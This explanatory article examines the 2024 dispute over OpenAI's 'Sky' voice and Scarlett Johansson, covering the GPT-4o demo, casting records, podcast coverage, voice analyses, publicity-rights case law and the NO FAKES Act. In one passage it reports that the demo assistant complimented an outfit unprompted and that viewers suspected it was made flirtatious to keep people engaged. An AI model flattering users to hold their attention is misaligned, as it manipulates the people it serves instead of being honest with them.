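# The Vergecast on Scarlett Johansson, OpenAI's "Sky" voice and GPT-4o (May 2024)

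## What happened between OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson?

The Vergecast is the podcast of The Verge, a technology news site. In May 2024 its hosts, Nilay Patel, David Pierce and Alex Cranz, spent parts of three episodes discussing a new talking version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and the company's subsequent dispute with the actress Scarlett Johansson. According to the notes for the last episode, The Verge's *ChatGPT has a Scarlett Johansson problem* (2024), the hosts wanted to work out what had happened, whether a lawsuit could succeed, and what it meant that "everyone immediately assumed the worst from OpenAI".

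In September 2023, OpenAI added Voice Mode to ChatGPT, which let users talk with the chatbot aloud and offered five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky. An actress whom OpenAI has declined to name recorded Sky. Many people who heard Sky in May 2024 thought of Johansson, and particularly of *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man (Joaquin Phoenix) who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Johansson voices the operating system, Samantha. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT, that she had refused, and that the company had then presented a voice "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI replied that Sky was a different woman speaking in her natural voice.

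### The demo of 13 May 2024

OpenAI introduced its new model, GPT-4o, in a livestream on a Monday. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, and several engineers talked to the assistant on a phone. According to The Verge's *ChatGPT will be able to talk to you like Scarlett Johansson*, they asked it for a bedtime story, then for more expression, then abruptly for a robotic voice, and had it sing the ending. They also interrupted it, used it as an interpreter and had it respond to what the phone's camera showed.

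The voice's manner drew much of the attention. In a recorded exchange included in a WVXU radio transcript (2024), a man named Rocky turned the camera on himself and asked how he looked. The voice suggested that he run a hand through his hair or "lean into the mad genius vibe". Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) reports that the assistant complimented somebody's outfit without being asked while the presenters were trying to wrap up the livestream, and that they ignored it. Some viewers wondered whether OpenAI had made the assistant flirtatious to keep people using it. Murati answered, in an interview for NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), that the model reacts to how people treat it: "It's not preset." That explanation fits the reply to Rocky better than the unprompted compliment.

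Most of what sounded new in GPT-4o came from a change in how it handled speech. The older Voice Mode used three models in sequence. The first transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. *Hello GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2024) puts the average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. This process also lost information. GPT-4 received only words, so it couldn't detect the user's tone, a second speaker or background noise, and it produced only text, so it couldn't laugh, sing or express emotion in its voice.

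GPT-4o replaced the chain with one neural network, which OpenAI had trained on text, images and audio together. OpenAI said it could respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, about the pace of human conversation. By the company's averages, it was about nine times faster than the GPT-3.5 version and seventeen times faster than the GPT-4 version. OpenAI's Olivier Godement told VentureBeat that the old mode was "a little laggy". It had paused for five seconds before each answer.

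This is why people could mistake a voice already on their phones for a new one. Murati told The Verge about a woman in the audience who had asked whether the assistant was supposed to be Johansson. When the woman learned that the voice was an old one, she guessed that she had failed to recognise it because it now had "so much personality and tonality". That is a good guess, because the timbre still came from the actress who recorded the voice, but the quick replies, laughter and teasing were new, and they are a large part of what a filmgoer would remember of Samantha.

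Few people could check the comparison for themselves because OpenAI released only GPT-4o's text and image features that day. It promised the new Voice Mode to paying subscribers "in the coming weeks", as a limited trial. Anyone who chose Sky in ChatGPT that week heard the slower, flatter version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026), and will shut off developers' access on 14 January 2027.

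### From the casting call to the pause

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a post the company published on 19 May and expanded three days later. In early 2023, OpenAI and outside casting directors wrote criteria for the voices, which should feel "timeless", inspire trust, and be warm and charismatic, with a "rich tone". The casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. Actors auditioned by recording scripted ChatGPT answers on topics such as mindfulness and travel plans. The casting team picked 14 actors, narrowed the list again and presented its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five. Those five flew to San Francisco to record in June and July.

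Altman spoke with Johansson and her team on 11 September 2023, after the recording sessions. She declined the job a week later through her agent. In her May 2024 statement, she cited only "personal reasons". That July, according to Fox News, she told The New York Times that the job "went against my core values".

In the same month, at the technology conference Dreamforce, Marc Benioff asked Altman for his favourite science-fiction film. Altman named *Her* and said it had "more than a little bit" inspired OpenAI. BGR's *Sam Altman’s lawyers probably wish this video clip of him raving* (2024) republished the clip after the dispute began. The longer quotation in Film Stories' *Her*, an essay on Altman and the film, is less damaging than the short one, because in it he applies the phrase "incredibly prophetic" to the idea that people would interact with AI by talking to it, not to Samantha's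 voice.

Sky and the other four voices launched on 25 September 2023, a week after Johansson's refusal. A Washington Post story, carried that same day by the Anchorage Daily News (2023), described Sky as sounding "somewhat similar" to Johansson and mentioned her part in *Her*. Peter Deng, OpenAI's vice president of consumer products, told the reporter that the company had not meant the voices to sound like any specific person. Sky had been public for almost eight months before the demo, and OpenAI knew throughout that at least one newspaper had compared it to Johansson's voice.

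Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024, before the demo on 13 May. After the demo, he wrote in a blog post that the new voice mode "feels like AI from the movies" and posted the single word "her" on X. Viewers were already making the comparison. The Daily Dot (2024) collected several of their posts from that day, including one user's view that the resemblance "has to be purposeful". Murati denied that it was, first to The Verge and then to NPR, where she said she had needed to go and listen to Johansson's voice.

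OpenAI says its conversations with Johansson's team about Sky began on 15 May. Late on Sunday 19 May, it announced on X that it was pausing the voice while it addressed questions about how it had chosen the voices, and it published the first version of its post on the casting. By then, *Saturday Night Live* had joked about the resemblance. Some people objected to the pause. *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024) quotes Ben Parry, an AI researcher outside the company, who thought it wrong to remove a voice "simply because it remotely resembles another person". Others asked why OpenAI had to withdraw the voice if it belonged to another actress.

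Johansson responded the next day, 20 May. She disclosed both of Altman's approaches and said that her lawyers had written twice to him and to OpenAI, asking for "the exact process" by which the company had made Sky. Altman replied within hours. Gerut (2024) printed the two statements together in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* and noted that the head of OpenAI's alignment team had resigned days before. Two days later, OpenAI added the date of Altman's first approach, among others, to its post. Sky remained unavailable, and in July *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* (Berger, 2024) still described it as taken down.

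### The two accounts

| | Johansson | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First approach, September 2023 | Altman wanted to hire her to voice ChatGPT, and said her voice would be "comforting to people" | Altman discussed her joining as a sixth voice, alongside the five that included Sky |
| Her answer | She declined | She declined |
| Second approach, May 2024 | Two days before the demo Altman asked her agent whether she would reconsider; the demo came out before they could talk | On 10 May Altman told her team about the launch and asked whether she might become "a future additional voice" |
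| The resemblance | Close friends and news outlets could not tell the voices apart, and Altman's "her" post insinuated that he intended this | Sky is another actress, and OpenAI never intended her to resemble Johansson |
| Why Sky came down | OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" after the lawyers' letters | OpenAI paused it "out of respect" for Johansson |

The two sides agree on the main events. Altman asked Johansson twice, and she refused the first time. By her account, the demo took place before she could answer the second request. Some of the remaining discrepancies are trivial. She said the second request came two days before the demo, but it was three days, from 10 to 13 May. She also said the demo came nine months after the first request, but it was eight.

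The role Altman offered Johansson matters more. If he wanted her as a sixth voice, Sky was not her replacement, because Sky was already one of the five. Johansson's statement seems to describe an offer to voice the whole system. In its podcast notes, The Verge went further and wrote that she had turned down offers "to play Sky herself", which neither she nor OpenAI had said.

The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI sought a voice like Johansson's. She was angry that Altman "would pursue" one, and many readers took this to mean that he had done so because she said no. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* that Altman asked, she declined, and the company "proceeded anyway" with the closest voice it could get. That cannot be right if OpenAI's dates are correct, because the actress who voiced Sky had finished her first recordings by the end of July and Altman did not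 speak to Johansson until September. Those dates call for some caution, since OpenAI is a party to the dispute and its chronology left out Altman's first approach until Johansson had made it public. But The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* found documents and witnesses that support the order of events.

That order of events still leaves room for a weaker version of her complaint. Somebody at OpenAI could have preferred Sky in the spring of 2023 because the voice reminded them of Samantha, before the company was considering an approach to Johansson. OpenAI denies this, and nothing in its published criteria points to it, although a warm, charismatic voice with a rich tone describes Johansson as well as many other actresses. Neither account explains why Altman approached her again three days before the launch, when OpenAI didn't need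 her for it.

Altman's post invited the comparison to "Her" even though he knew that Johansson, the film's star, had refused him once and that his second request was still open. Plenty of viewers with no stake in the matter made the same comparison that afternoon, because the film naturally comes to mind when a computer starts chatting like a person. The post is weak evidence of where Sky came from, but it does make Johansson's suspicion reasonable. Altman's apology did not address that suspicion: "We are sorry to Ms. Johansson that we didn't communicate better."

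OpenAI's work on the voice after the first recordings is the least examined part of the story. Its post describes the 2023 casting over several paragraphs but covers the actors' later work in one clause, which mentions "additional work for audio research and new voice capabilities in GPT‑4o". The company doesn't say when the actors did that work or what it asked them to do. Yet Johansson was upset by the voice in the May 2024 demo, which had new laughter and timing. A casting record from a year earlier can show who the actress was, but not what anyone later told her, or the model, to sound like.

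## What did The Vergecast say about it?

The Vergecast discussed the subject three times in eight days. On 17 May 2024 the hosts had only a product demo to discuss, but by 24 May they also had Johansson's statement, Altman's reply and The Washington Post's report on the casting. Most of the evidence for what they said comes from The Verge's show notes, which list the subjects and some recommended reading but leave out the conversation, so they are a poor guide to what Patel, Pierce and Cranz each concluded.

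### The episodes of 17 and 21 May

In the first episode, The Verge's *AI assistants are so back* (2024), the three hosts discussed OpenAI's demo alongside the "very similar stuff" that Google had announced a day later at I/O, its developer conference. According to the episode's amused notes, if Silicon Valley got its way, an "all-knowing, ultra-helpful, maybe slightly too flirty virtual assistant" would write all of users' emails, code and jokes for them. The industry had been pursuing the same goal since Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, and the hosts asked what such assistants are for and whether the new ones make fewer mistakes. The second question was a useful check on the excitement over the demo, since a voice that laughs and answers quickly is nicer to listen to but no more likely to be right.

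The flirting was still a joke at this point, because Johansson hadn't complained publicly and OpenAI hadn't disclosed its talks with her team.

The second episode, The Verge's *Microsoft is in its AI PC era*, came out on Tuesday 21 May. Most of the interest that day was in the Copilot Plus PCs, laptops built to run AI features, which Microsoft had announced the day before. About 24 minutes in, the Verge reporter Kylie Robison joined to discuss the GPT-4o event, the removal of Sky and the recent departures from OpenAI. There had been rumours before the event of a search engine or GPT-5, but OpenAI showed neither.

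The notes for that episode don't mention Johansson's statement, probably because of the timing. Gerut's Fortune story about the statement is timestamped 8.16 p.m. Eastern time on Monday. If the hosts recorded on Monday afternoon, which seems likely, they knew that OpenAI had paused the voice but not that Altman had twice asked Johansson for hers. Without those requests, the pause looks like a company backing away from an awkward resemblance, but the requests make it much harder to believe that nobody had thought of the resemblance before.

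### The episode of 24 May

The third episode's title is about Johansson, but the hosts spent more time on Microsoft's developer conference. According to Recall, a service that summarises recordings automatically, they spent more than 37 minutes on the conference, then just under 22 minutes on OpenAI, from 41:20 to 63:13. Recall's summary contains obvious errors, so it is useful for locating subjects but not for establishing what anyone said or thought. The hosts must have recorded the episode on or after Thursday 23 May, because they also discussed the lawsuit that the US Justice Department filed that day against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster.

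In his notes for The Verge, Pierce wrote that not everyone thought Sky sounded like Samantha, "but enough people noticed" for it to become a story. He said the hosts still didn't know the full timeline, who knew what, or what Altman did when Johansson said no, and concluded that "it's all just weird". Some of The Verge's headlines that week made stronger claims. One on the reading list begins "Scarlett Johansson told OpenAI not to use her voice", but her statement describes turning down an offer, and she had no obvious reason in September 2023 to forbid an imitation she didn't know about. In another headline, the voice sounds "just like her", although Pierce wrote that not everyone heard the resemblance.

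The discussion of why people assumed the worst went well beyond Sky. It covered the conflicting accounts of how OpenAI made the voice, employees' worries about safety, and whether anyone at the company could restrain Altman. These subjects help explain why so few people believed OpenAI, but they are much less useful for judging whether it was telling the truth about Sky, because a company can be careless about safety and still have hired a different actress. Not all the suspicion was aimed at OpenAI. The episode's introduction dealt with technology products that fall short of their promises and with Google search answers that had drawn on jokes from Reddit.

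On whether a case could succeed, the notes point listeners to a Verge article headed "Lawyers say OpenAI could be in real trouble with Scarlett Johansson". The segment also touched on earlier suits by the singer Tom Waits and the game-show presenter Vanna White. The hosts then discussed whether AI companies may use people's work and likeness without asking. They covered the training of models on copyrighted material, the music industry's licensing practices, and whether more celebrities might sue over their right of publicity, which is a person's right under US state law to control the commercial use of their identity.

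This joins two different complaints. A company that trains a model on a song has used the song. If OpenAI's account of Sky is right, it used no recording of Johansson, and her complaint would be that the voice evoked her. Both complaints are about consent, and on that point her case was unusually easy to follow. Most people whose writing or music was used to train a model never heard from the company. Altman asked Johansson and she said no, so when a voice like hers appeared anyway, the public could see that she had refused and that her refusal seemed to have made no difference.

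The reading list on The Verge's page recommends six pieces on "ScarJo vs. ChatGPT". Four are The Verge's own, covering the withdrawal of Sky, the talks with Johansson, her statement and the law. The fifth is the Post's report, whose headline states that OpenAI didn't copy her voice. The last is The Atlantic's "OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game". Judging by their headlines, none of the six is about whether the assistant is any good, which had been the main question a week earlier, on 17 May. The hosts deserve credit for including the Post's report, since it was the best evidence available in OpenAI's favour and went against the tone of the other headlines.

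### Other podcasts that week

Hard Fork, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton's New York Times podcast, covered the dispute on the same day. The notes to its episode *ScarJo vs. ChatGPT + Neuralink's First Patient Opens Up + Microsoft's A.I. PCs* call it "more drama at OpenAI" and suggest that "something got lost in translation" after Johansson said no. Their reading list includes both her story and a report on leaked documents about OpenAI's aggressive tactics towards former employees. None of the six pieces on The Verge's page is about former employees, although the Vergecast hosts did discuss the company's safety culture.

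A day later, in NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024), the presenter Scott Detrow said that Johansson had declined, "but when the company released a voice assistant" it sounded a lot like her. Sky was released after she declined, but his account leaves out the earlier recording dates, which the Post had already reported. A listener could easily have thought that Sky was made to replace her.

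*Episode: Austin vs Linch on OpenAI*, a conversation recorded on 22 May and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a discussion of non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promise not to criticise the company. One speaker thought such agreements at another firm, Wave, were "pretty fine and normal", because employers want to avoid ugly fights in the press with people who leave.

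### The Verge's owner and OpenAI

Vox Media, which owns The Verge, announced a partnership with OpenAI on 29 May, five days after the third episode. The announcement, OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), lists The Verge among the publications included. According to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), the agreement runs for several years. It lets OpenAI train models on Vox Media's archives and use its current articles to answer questions in ChatGPT, with citations and links. Vox Media can also use OpenAI's technology, including in a tool that recommends gifts to shoppers and in Forte, its ad-targeting system.

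In a staff memo, printed in full in VentureBeat's *OpenAI partners with The Atlantic and The Verge publisher Vox Media* (2024), Vox Media's president, Pam Wasserstein, added that OpenAI will pay for the content and that the contract limits how much of a summary ChatGPT may display. Neither company gave a price. A spokeswoman for Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, declined to share the terms with The Verge for its own report, *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI*. That report lists two other deals for comparison: an estimated $250 million over five years for News Corp, and between $5 million and $10 million for the Financial Times.

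The timing looks awkward because a contract of this kind takes more than five days to negotiate, so Vox Media's executives were almost certainly talking to OpenAI while the hosts were discussing whether to trust it. There is no sign that the talks softened the coverage, though. The Verge's headlines were, if anything, too hard on OpenAI, and the announced terms concern licensing and products and contain nothing about what journalists may write. The staff also seem not to have known about the talks. The Vox Media Union, which represents The Verge's journalists among others, said that its members had learned of the deal "without warning", according to *Journalists "deeply troubled" by OpenAI's content deals with Vox, The Atlantic* (2024). That doesn't settle whether Patel, who was part of management as The Verge's editor-in-chief, had heard anything beforehand.

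The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI on the same Wednesday, so five of the six pieces on the Vergecast's reading list came from publishers that were OpenAI's paid partners within a week of the episode. The New York Times, which owns Hard Fork, had the opposite interest because it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and had spent $1 million on the case. These interests do not show that either podcast bent its coverage to suit its owner, but they are a reason to check who owns a podcast before treating its view of OpenAI as an outsider's, especially for anything The Verge published after 29 May.

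Wasserstein also wrote in her memo that scraping Vox Media's sites to train AI models without its consent broke both copyright law and the company's terms of use, and she presented the deal as a way to get paid under clear rules. But the company could consent without asking its writers, because a publisher normally owns what its staff write. Unlike Johansson, a Verge reporter with ten years of articles in the archive could not turn OpenAI down. The union had "serious concerns" about the partnership but no power to refuse it either.

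## Did OpenAI copy her voice, and could she have won in court?

In May 2024, people who said that OpenAI had "copied" Johansson could mean three things. Some thought the company had built Sky from recordings of her. Others thought it had hired an actress because she sounded like Johansson, or had coached the actress to sound like her. The mildest complaint was that the public would take the voice for Johansson's, whatever OpenAI had intended. There is good evidence that OpenAI did not use recordings of Johansson, but much less about why it chose this actress. Whether the public mistook the voice for Johansson's depends partly on how strict a test a court would apply.

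### What The Washington Post found

On 22 May 2024, The Washington Post reported that the flier for OpenAI's casting call had asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It did not ask for anyone like Johansson. OpenAI hired the actress behind Sky in June 2023, about three months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client's safety, said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The Post's reporter listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky's.

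The actress's first voice test is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. If she already sounded like Sky then, OpenAI did not need Johansson's recordings to make the voice. A reporter judged the likeness by ear, which is less reliable than a laboratory analysis, but a clone of Johansson's voice would be unlikely to match the actress's natural speech.

In a statement, the actress said the backlash sometimes felt personal because Sky was her natural voice, and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, had spent many hours listening to the actress and thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson. But Jang acknowledged that the two shared "a breathiness and huskiness", which is a significant concession because Johansson's voice is known for those qualities.

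Jang also said that Murati alone had the power to decide on the voices, and that Altman had been on a world tour for much of the casting. Altman's role matters because he was the one known to love the film. But NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) noted that it was still unknown whether he had privately suggested Johansson to the casting team as an inspiration.

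OpenAI supplied the documents, and the people who spoke to the Post had either worked for the company or represented someone who had. All of them would have had to coordinate closely to mislead the paper in the same way. A more serious problem is that a casting flier shows only what OpenAI told applicants it wanted, not why the company chose this voice or later picked Sky for the GPT-4o demo.

The Post found one detail that counts mildly against the idea that OpenAI was trying to recreate Samantha. Before the auditions, Jang had begun working on ChatGPT's personality with a film director OpenAI had hired. They wanted the chatbot to turn down a user who asked it to be his girlfriend, a request Samantha accepts in *Her*, and the director helped write the reply "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant".

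### Comparing the voices

NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with Johansson. The researchers used several AI models to measure how closely Sky's voice in OpenAI's May demos resembled the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer than 98% of the others. Roughly a dozen were at least as close, and Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored closer than hers.

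Visar Berisha, the computer scientist who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". Sky's voice was slightly higher-pitched and more expressive than Johansson's in *Her*, and slightly less breathy. The researchers also estimated the length of the throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce each voice, and got the same result for both.

The resemblance people heard was therefore real, but the comparison does little to explain how it came about. Any voice measured against 600 actresses will have a dozen in its closest 2%. Listeners had already noticed the likeness to Johansson, so she was an obvious person to test and a high score was to be expected. Hathaway and Russell could have cited much the same acoustic evidence, and it would not have suggested that OpenAI had copied them. The audio also came from the new GPT-4o voice, so some of the expressiveness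 the researchers measured may have come from the model rather than the actress.

In a second test, DeepMedia, a company that sells deepfake detection, checked more directly whether the two voices belonged to the same person, using voice-recognition software it had trained on real and synthetic speech. According to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024), the software found no evidence of a match, and DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, thought it "very unlikely" that OpenAI had cloned her voice. DeepMedia had an interest in the publicity, but its result fits both the Arizona State comparison and the voice test that the Post's reporter heard. Gupta added that no system is perfect and that only OpenAI knows what it used. A test like this also couldn't detect whether Johansson's films were in the audio OpenAI used to train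 GPT-4o.

### The right of publicity in California

Johansson's most obvious legal claim was under the right of publicity. By the count in *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016), 31 states recognised this right in some form. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has two versions of it, one in a statute and one that judges developed case by case.

The statute, section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, forbids anyone to knowingly use another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without consent. The person can recover their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use that weren't counted in those losses. A court can add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. If OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice from recordings, this would have been the natural claim. But the courts have read "voice" to mean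 the person's actual voice. If Sky's voice belonged to another actress, the statute would not have helped Johansson, even if the two women sounded alike.

The judge-made right is broader because it protects a person's identity. A plaintiff generally must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to its own advantage, without consent, and caused the plaintiff harm. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that right to imitation in three decisions.

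### Midler, Waits and White

The facts of the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988) are the closest to Johansson's version of events. In 1985, the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making car commercials for Ford with hit songs of the 1970s. It called the singer Bette Midler's manager, who declined after learning that the request was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years. It played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought Midler was singing in the commercial.

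Young & Rubicam had a licence for the song, and section 3344 didn't apply because the voice was Hedwig's. The judges still ruled that a company commits a tort, or civil wrong, when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. They did not rule that every imitation in an advertisement is unlawful.

At trial, the jury had to decide whether the imitation was deliberate. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), company officials conceded that Hedwig had been told to imitate Midler. The jury awarded $400,000. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Midler v. Young & Rubicam Inc* (1991), citing the similarity of the recordings, the choice of a former backing singer and Hedwig's testimony about her instructions. It refused punitive damages, partly because the rule had been so new.

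Tom Waits won far more in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 1992). The agency Tracy-Locke had based a Doritos radio commercial on one of his songs, although he was known for refusing to do advertisements. It auditioned Stephen Carter, who had spent more than ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice, and the creative team "did a double take". The musical director warned Carter that he might lose the job because he sounded too much like Waits. At the recording session, an executive producer tried to make Carter tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the result. The agency recorded a safer version with another singer and warned Frito-Lay of the legal risk, but still recommended Carter's version.

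The jury awarded Waits $375,000 for the misuse of his voice, including $200,000 for distress, plus $2 million in punitive damages. It also awarded him $100,000 for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The appeals court removed the $100,000 because it paid him twice for the same loss, which left him $2.375 million and his legal fees.

The trial judge had told the jurors that it was "not enough that they were reminded" of Waits. People who knew his voice had to believe he was the one singing. The defendants accepted that instruction, so the appeals court gave no opinion on whether the law requires so much, a question that would have mattered a great deal to Johansson.

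Nobody could have been fooled in that way by the advertisement in *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1992. It promoted Samsung's video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's presenter, had neither agreed to the advertisement nor been paid for it, and Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad among themselves. The judges agreed that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under section 3344, but they allowed her claims under the judge-made right and the Lanham Act to go to trial. Samsung could violate the judge-made right by taking her identity, even without using her name, face or voice. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, a page for a course on communication law.

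### How Sky compares

Johansson would have had no trouble showing that her voice was widely known. The *Midler* rule mentions singers, but the judges relied on the fact that people can recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone. A court could easily have extended that reasoning to an actress who had played a whole part without appearing on screen. It is less certain that her voice is distinctive. In *Waits*, the trial judge defined a distinctive voice as one that people can tell apart from other singers' voices. OpenAI's lawyers could have called the Arizona State researchers to testify that two other film stars' voices were often closer to Sky's than Johansson's was.

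Deliberate imitation would have been harder for her to prove. In her favor, Altman had asked for her voice twice and then posted the title of her film on the day of the demo. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that OpenAI would have to explain why it had contacted her days before the launch if it didn't want to sound like her. The *Midler* judges had similarly questioned why Ford would ask Midler to sing if her voice had no value to the company. Mitch Glazier, who runs the record companies' trade association, compared the two cases and thought that Johansson might have a strong claim.

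The comparison fails because the order of events was different. Young & Rubicam looked for a substitute after Midler declined, whereas OpenAI had already hired the Sky actress when Altman approached Johansson. His requests and the "her" post came too late to explain that choice. There is also no evidence of an instruction like the one Hedwig received, which was among the strongest points against Young & Rubicam. In its first denial, quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI said that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", which is almost the wording of the *Midler* rule.

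Hedwig and Carter were both doing impressions, whereas the Sky actress says she was speaking normally. A court would be reluctant to let a famous woman stop a less famous one from earning a living with her natural voice. Johansson's lawyers could have answered that the complaint was against OpenAI, not the actress, and relied on *White* to argue that choosing someone because she naturally sounds like a star takes the same thing from the star as coaching an impressionist. This argument is reasonable, but it needs proof of why OpenAI chose the actress, or of what it asked her to do before the GPT-4o demo.

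The judge's instruction in *Waits* would have hurt Johansson too, because many people who compared Sky to Samantha seem to have been reminded of a film rather than convinced that Johansson had voiced Sky. She did say that close friends and news outlets could not tell the voices apart, and Waits used similar evidence. *White* would have suited her case better. A talking computer with a warm, teasing voice might not identify anybody by itself, but it points fairly clearly to one actress when the company's chief executive also posts the film's title.

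She could also have claimed false endorsement, which would have required showing that consumers were likely to think she had approved the product. The Verge's *Lawyers say OpenAI could be in real trouble with Scarlett Johansson* warned that OpenAI could face consequences "whether the company did so intentionally or not". That is hard to reconcile with the word "deliberately" in *Midler*, but it fits false endorsement, where intent was only one of eight factors the court considered in *White*. Johansson's refusal was private until 20 May, so someone watching the demo could easily have assumed that she had agreed. But Sky had been available in ChatGPT for almost eight months, under a name with no connection to her.

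Pausing the voice would not have ended her claim, just as Waits could still sue after his commercial had finished its run. But OpenAI paused it within a week of the demo, which would have limited any damages for the new version. It would also have made OpenAI look less reckless than Tracy-Locke, which knew about the problem and went ahead. Johansson's lawyers would have replied that OpenAI had been selling the older version since September.

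On the evidence now public, Johansson would probably have lost a claim that depended on deliberate imitation. She would have had a better but still uncertain chance with claims based on *White* and false endorsement. Purvi Patel Albers, a trademark lawyer, told The Verge that "case law supports" Johansson's position, which seems too confident given that evidence.

But a lawsuit would have let her look for more evidence. Ryan Sulkin, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI's use of Scarlett Johansson-like voice in ChatGPT exposed gaps*, said the two sides would have had to examine how OpenAI made the voice, what it used to train the AI and what it intended. *Waits* shows how much such evidence can matter. A casting notice from Tracy-Locke would not have mentioned the double take at Carter's audition or the musical director's warning. OpenAI may have had no such moment, but she could have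 found out only from its own files and staff.

### What happened to the case and the law

Johansson had not sued when the ABA Journal's article appeared in autumn 2024. There has been no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement since, though a private settlement is possible. An August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked*, still referred to OpenAI's "impersonation" of her, a claim no court has examined.

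Other people have sued over the use of their actual voices. Book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems and other voice technology, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In August 2026, the companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the suits. The narrators' complaint is about recordings, so they don't need to prove that anyone imitated them.

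Congress took an interest in Johansson's case, and a subcommittee invited her to testify. The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over digital replicas (computer-made copies) of a person's voice or appearance. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, explains that it would cover everyone, famous or not, and make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing a replica without permission. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean have introduced a version in the House of Representatives (Office of Congresswoman María Elvira Salazar, 2026).

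The bill has not become law. On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried it could cover satire, such as The Onion's, or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech, and her co-sponsor Chris Coons called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without addressing the real harm that replicas do to privacy.

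Even if the bill passes, it may do little for someone in Johansson's position. A right over replicas would help her if a company had cloned her voice, but if OpenAI's account is true, it replicated the voice of the Sky actress, who had agreed to it.

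## Why did so many people assume the worst of OpenAI?

In the week before Johansson published her statement on 20 May 2024, both leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research left, one with a public rebuke, and Vox reported that the company's exit contracts stopped former employees from criticising it. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had accused Altman of a lack of candour. People who followed the company therefore saw Johansson's complaint as the latest of several, and some of the earlier ones rested on better evidence than hers.

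### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was not "consistently candid in his communications", a phrase Platformer recalled during the voice dispute. The board gave the public no examples. Three senior researchers resigned within a day, according to The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). One of them, Aleksander Madry, ran the evaluation of AI risks, so the split was not simply over whether to worry about safety.

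Most of the staff then threatened to quit unless Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to fire Altman and had told him the news, but now wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Altman returned after five days. The revolt seemed to vindicate him, although the employees also had money at stake. Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that their equity could be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary startup.

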